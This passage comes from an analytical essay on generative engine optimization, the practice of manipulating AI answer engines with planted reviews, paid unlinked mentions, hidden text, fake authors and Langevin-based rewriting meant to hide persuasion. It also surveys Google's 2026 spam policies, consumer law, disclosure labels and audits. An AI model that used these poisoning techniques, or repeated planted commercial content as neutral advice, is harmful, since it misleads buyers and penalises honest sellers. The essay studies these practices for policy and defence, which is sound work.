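The case against a ban is therefore weakest for dangerous products and for buyers who rely on the answer. Many buyers probably rely on it, since few click through to the sources, although some may check a shop's reviews later. Buyers also have the least information to check about obscure products, which need the content most.

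Requiring a label on synthetic content is a possible compromise, but it could take away part of the benefit to good newcomers. If consumers think less of any product that they catch using synthetic content, they might also think less of one that is labeled as using it.

Another idea is to let a program optimise the text but stop it from changing the facts. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes a method based on Langevin dynamics. The program gives each version a score, called its energy, and repeatedly makes small changes to lower that score, with some randomness so that it doesn't settle on the first passable version. Better ranking lowers the energy, and further constraints protect the text's quality and factual consistency.

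The method is also designed to make readers less likely to notice an attempt to manipulate them. That conflicts with the purpose of Martinez's disclosure test, because text can be accurate and still hide that it is advertising. Factual consistency is also a weaker standard than truth. If the maker falsely calls the motor silent on the original page, a perfectly consistent rewrite will repeat that claim.

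### Google's spam policy

Google extended the definition of spam in its search policy on 15 May 2026. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes this as a clarification, which implies that the policy already applied to AI answers.

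Google's rules, as of late November 2026, forbid several things that a projector maker might try. They ban hidden text, such as white words on a white background or letters of size zero. They also ban "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's guide to AI features applies this ban to making a separate page for every fan-out query when the main aim is to manipulate AI answers. Sending a blogger a free projector in exchange for a post with a link counts as link spam, unless the link carries a tag that withholds ranking credit. Since July, a separate guideline has covered fake reviews and undisclosed incentives for reviews.

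Paid mentions without links are less clearly covered. Search Engine Journal's *Prediction* reports that several companies openly sell mentions and places in "best of" lists to influence AI answers, usually without disclosure. The link rule applies only if the placement contains a link that passes ranking credit. An AI answer can repeat a product's name even if the placement has no link, so a seller may lose little by leaving the link out. The broad new definition could cover unlinked paid mentions, but Google's guide only advises that inauthentic mentions help less than people think.

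Google both investigates and judges violations, using automated systems and human review to find them. Most of the rules depend on what it believes a page is for. Violators are ranked lower or removed from the results. Google notifies site owners of a manual penalty under its site reputation policy, and they can ask it to reconsider. A site that loses rank in an automated update may have to follow the rules for months before it recovers.

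The penalty also falls on the site that hosts the content, which may not belong to the person who wrote it. Google's policy covers spam posts in forum threads, even though Google acknowledges that the forum's owner often doesn't know about them. If Google demotes the whole forum, the seller who planted the post loses only one comment, but honest complaints about humming motors also become harder to find.

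### What the spam updates show

Google launched its June 2026 spam update six weeks after changing the definition. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) dates the rollout to 24–26 June. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Google called it "a normal spam update". Google's announcement didn't mention AI answers. The timing alone isn't evidence that Google was acting against GEO.

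Two more updates followed, in August and September. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) reports that the September update ran for two weeks, until 8 October, and that Google wouldn't disclose what share of searches it affected. Google called this update normal as well.

These updates can affect AI answers. GSQi (2026), a search consultant's blog, reports that sites hit by the August update can also lose visibility in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in ChatGPT when it relies on Google's results. *Prediction* found signs that companies' self-promotional lists have become less effective in AI Overviews. Both authors advise sites that have lost traffic, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject but also lets them see many affected sites.

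Neither report shows whether honest sellers gained. To find out, a tester would have to compare truthful and inflated pages of the same kind before and after an update. If both fell equally, Google would have reduced the amount of promotion without rewarding honesty.

In October, Google also began treating fake authors as a form of deception, according to Search Engine Journal. The new guidance mentions invented names, AI-generated portraits and false credentials, which would cover the forged experts in SearchGEO. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) raises the possibility that Google is now issuing more manual penalties but does not confirm it.

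Google has weakened its site reputation policy in Europe. The policy targets outside content that a trusted site publishes mainly so that the content benefits from the site's ranking, such as a projector advertisement on a university's website. After talks with the European Commission, Google stopped applying manual penalties under this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area (EEA) from 30 August. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that Google may instead rank the section containing such content separately from the rest of the site there. Google argues that too broad a reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act could stop it from protecting search results.

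A buyer in Paris and one in New York may therefore get different results from the same page, so anyone testing GEO on such pages shouldn't pool the two sets of results.

### Consumer law

Google can demote a fake review, but it can't fine the author. Consumer law allows fines and applies to sellers on every engine. The main rules on fake reviews apply to ordinary shopping sites and were not written with GEO in mind.

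| Law | Who is liable | What the authority must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews, in force since October 2024 | Businesses that write, sell or buy fake reviews | The reviewer doesn't exist or the review misrepresents their experience; a buyer of reviews must also have known or had reason to know | More than $50,000 per violation |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose review rules began in April 2025 | Traders who submit or commission fake reviews, and those who publish reviews without reasonable checks | The review isn't based on a genuine experience, or the publisher's checks were inadequate | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher |
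| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose review rules began in May 2022 | Traders who submit or commission false reviews | The review is false and promotes a product | National laws differ; for coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Sellers, and firms that organise fake reviews for them | The promotion is false or misleading | 2 million yuan |

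None of these laws requires an authority to prove that an AI answer changed. If it can show that the reviewer doesn't exist, it doesn't need to know which pages ChatGPT retrieved, so the laws are more useful against GEO than they might seem. The US and Chinese rules also cover agencies that produce fake reviews for clients.

Other provisions cover the remaining cases. The FTC rule forbids a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent, so the projector maker can't publish its top-ten list under an invented magazine's name. EU and UK law forbid traders from posing as consumers, which the maker does when it answers its own forum question. Both laws also restrict misleading omissions, which would help with the page that never mentions the hum.

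These laws apply less clearly to text that only a machine reads. Under the FTC rule, a consumer review must, among other things, appear on a site that collects and displays such evaluations. A forum thread may not qualify, so the FTC might have to rely on its rules about testimonials or its general powers against deception. The laws are even harder to apply to hidden text, because no consumer sees it before the engine turns it into a recommendation.

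AI summaries could also create duties for shopping sites. The UK rules cover information derived from reviews, which seems to include an AI summary shown above customer reviews. A shop that made no reasonable effort to keep out fake reviews might be liable for a summary based on them. It is unclear whether an answer engine that quotes a forum has the same duty.

It is also uncertain whether any authority has fined a company for GEO under these laws. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to govern GEO, cites two FTC guides on labelling advertisements but no FTC case against a GEO firm. It also cites an entry about the Chinese recommendations of fictitious or low-quality products, but that entry is in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and isn't a finding of liability.

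China's 2026 campaign began with the broadcast about the invented wristband. The broadcast and the official warnings around it show that the authorities disapprove of the practice, but they don't show what a regulator could prove against a particular seller.

### Why proof is difficult

A regulator who found a sentence on Reddit like the ones Zhang and colleagues tested would see what looks like an ordinary user's recommendation. The text rarely shows whether a seller planted it, so the regulator needs payment records, account data or messages between the seller and its agency. Platforms and agencies hold most of that evidence.

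The author may also be an affiliate, an enthusiastic customer or even a rival. If regulators or Google punished every product that fake reviews praised, a rival could plant clumsy praise for an honest maker's projector and then report it. This is a practical concern because Google has allowed its staff to use spam reports for manual penalties since April. Requiring proof that the seller paid for or wrote the text protects the honest maker, but also sellers who use intermediaries.

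When an engine doesn't disclose which pages it retrieved, it is much harder to measure the harm done by a fake review, but hardly any harder to prove that the review is fake. A competitor seeking compensation would have to show that buyers saw the recommendation, that the fake review caused it and that those buyers would otherwise have bought the competitor's projector. Southern (2026) also cites research from Cornell Tech on how hard it is to enforce the rules at the source, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

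High maximum penalties don't help much if cases are rare. Suppose that 20 fake reviews earn a US seller an extra $40,000 (an invented figure). With a penalty of $50,000 for each review, the total is $1 million, and the reviews stop being profitable once the chance of a penalty exceeds

40,000 ÷ (20 × 50,000) = 4%

If the court imposes only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to exceed 40%.

### Disclosure in the answer

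Much GEO would remain legal even with perfect enforcement, because its claims are true. Wen and colleagues argue in a position paper that such GEO is still a problem when buyers can't tell advice from marketing. Search engines label the advertisements on a results page, but an AI answer can repeat a sponsored article's argument as if it were the engine's own.

Wen and colleagues want engines to add a label when a source with commercial backing supports an important claim. Engines would rely on clear signals, such as affiliate links, sponsorship tags and structured information about funding. Wen and colleagues would rather miss some cases than apply false labels. The label would explain that commercial backing doesn't make a claim wrong. They also want policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to answer engines.

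Critics object that labels are unreliable and can reduce trust in accurate information. Wen and colleagues reply that this is a reason to use precise labels and test them on users first. That addresses false labels, but not sellers who hide their involvement. For illustration, suppose an engine reads 100 pages with commercial backing, of which 40 declare it and 60 don't. A detector that relies only on declarations can label the 40 correctly and still miss the other 60. If buyers trust labelled pages less, sellers who disclose their backing lose customers to those who hide it.

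Wen and colleagues recognise this incentive and propose that engines demote or exclude sources with hidden commercial influence. But engines would first have to detect that influence, and evidence of it is the hardest to get. Labels would probably work best where a platform already knows who paid, such as when the engine's operator also sold the advertisement.

The position paper also recommends a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence. The links in current products let buyers check only what the engine selected, and a buyer can't challenge the omission of a complaint they never saw. Few buyers would open the panel, judging by how rarely they click on sources now, but journalists and consumer organisations could use it on everyone's behalf.

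Even with better filters, disclosure rules would still be needed if buyers have a right to know about commercial influence when nobody has lied to them, as Martinez's fourth test assumes. Filters may well stop more false or low-quality text, but they don't reveal who paid for an accurate article.

### Audits by outsiders

Wen and colleagues propose that researchers or regulators put a fixed set of questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then repeat them weekly. The auditors would record the answers and citations, and measure how often each source appears, how prominent it is and how long it keeps appearing. This would detect a brand that suddenly appears in many answers, and show how long a false recommendation persists after a complaint.

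Researchers ran a small experiment with 30 pairs of questions that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. The cited domains differed between the two versions in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o, 83% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for the three Gemini models. They conclude that small changes in wording can lead an engine to different evidence.

The experiment didn't repeat identical questions as a baseline, so some of the 100% must be Gemini's ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o's low figure could be misleading if the model often didn't search, since two answers without citations count as identical. Auditors should ask each version of a question several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

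Repeated runs are affordable. According to the position paper, 10,000 questions cost between $50 and $325, depending on the service and whether it also writes an answer. Asking 500 shopping questions seven times a day for two weeks takes 49,000 runs, which would cost about $1,600 at the highest price. Paying people to check the product claims would cost far more.

Access could be a bigger obstacle than money. Google's spam policy forbids automated queries to its search engine without express permission, so an auditor can't simply collect thousands of AI Overviews. The position paper's estimates rely on the paid programming interfaces that companies offer to software developers, but Martinez warns that these may not behave like the product consumers use. A regulator could require companies to let approved auditors query the real product.

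Wen and colleagues suggest building on existing programmes for supervised testing, such as the AI sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires. Companies would give auditors controlled access and summary reports on which sources are eligible for retrieval, without revealing trade secrets. Such reports could expose a broad bias against small sites, but they probably wouldn't explain why one buyer was recommended a humming projector.

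That would require the engine to store the pages in its context, at least for a sample of answers. Martinez recommends that engines keep logs of where their claims came from. An auditor could remove a suspected fake review from the stored pages, rerun the question many times and count how often the projector disappears from the answer.
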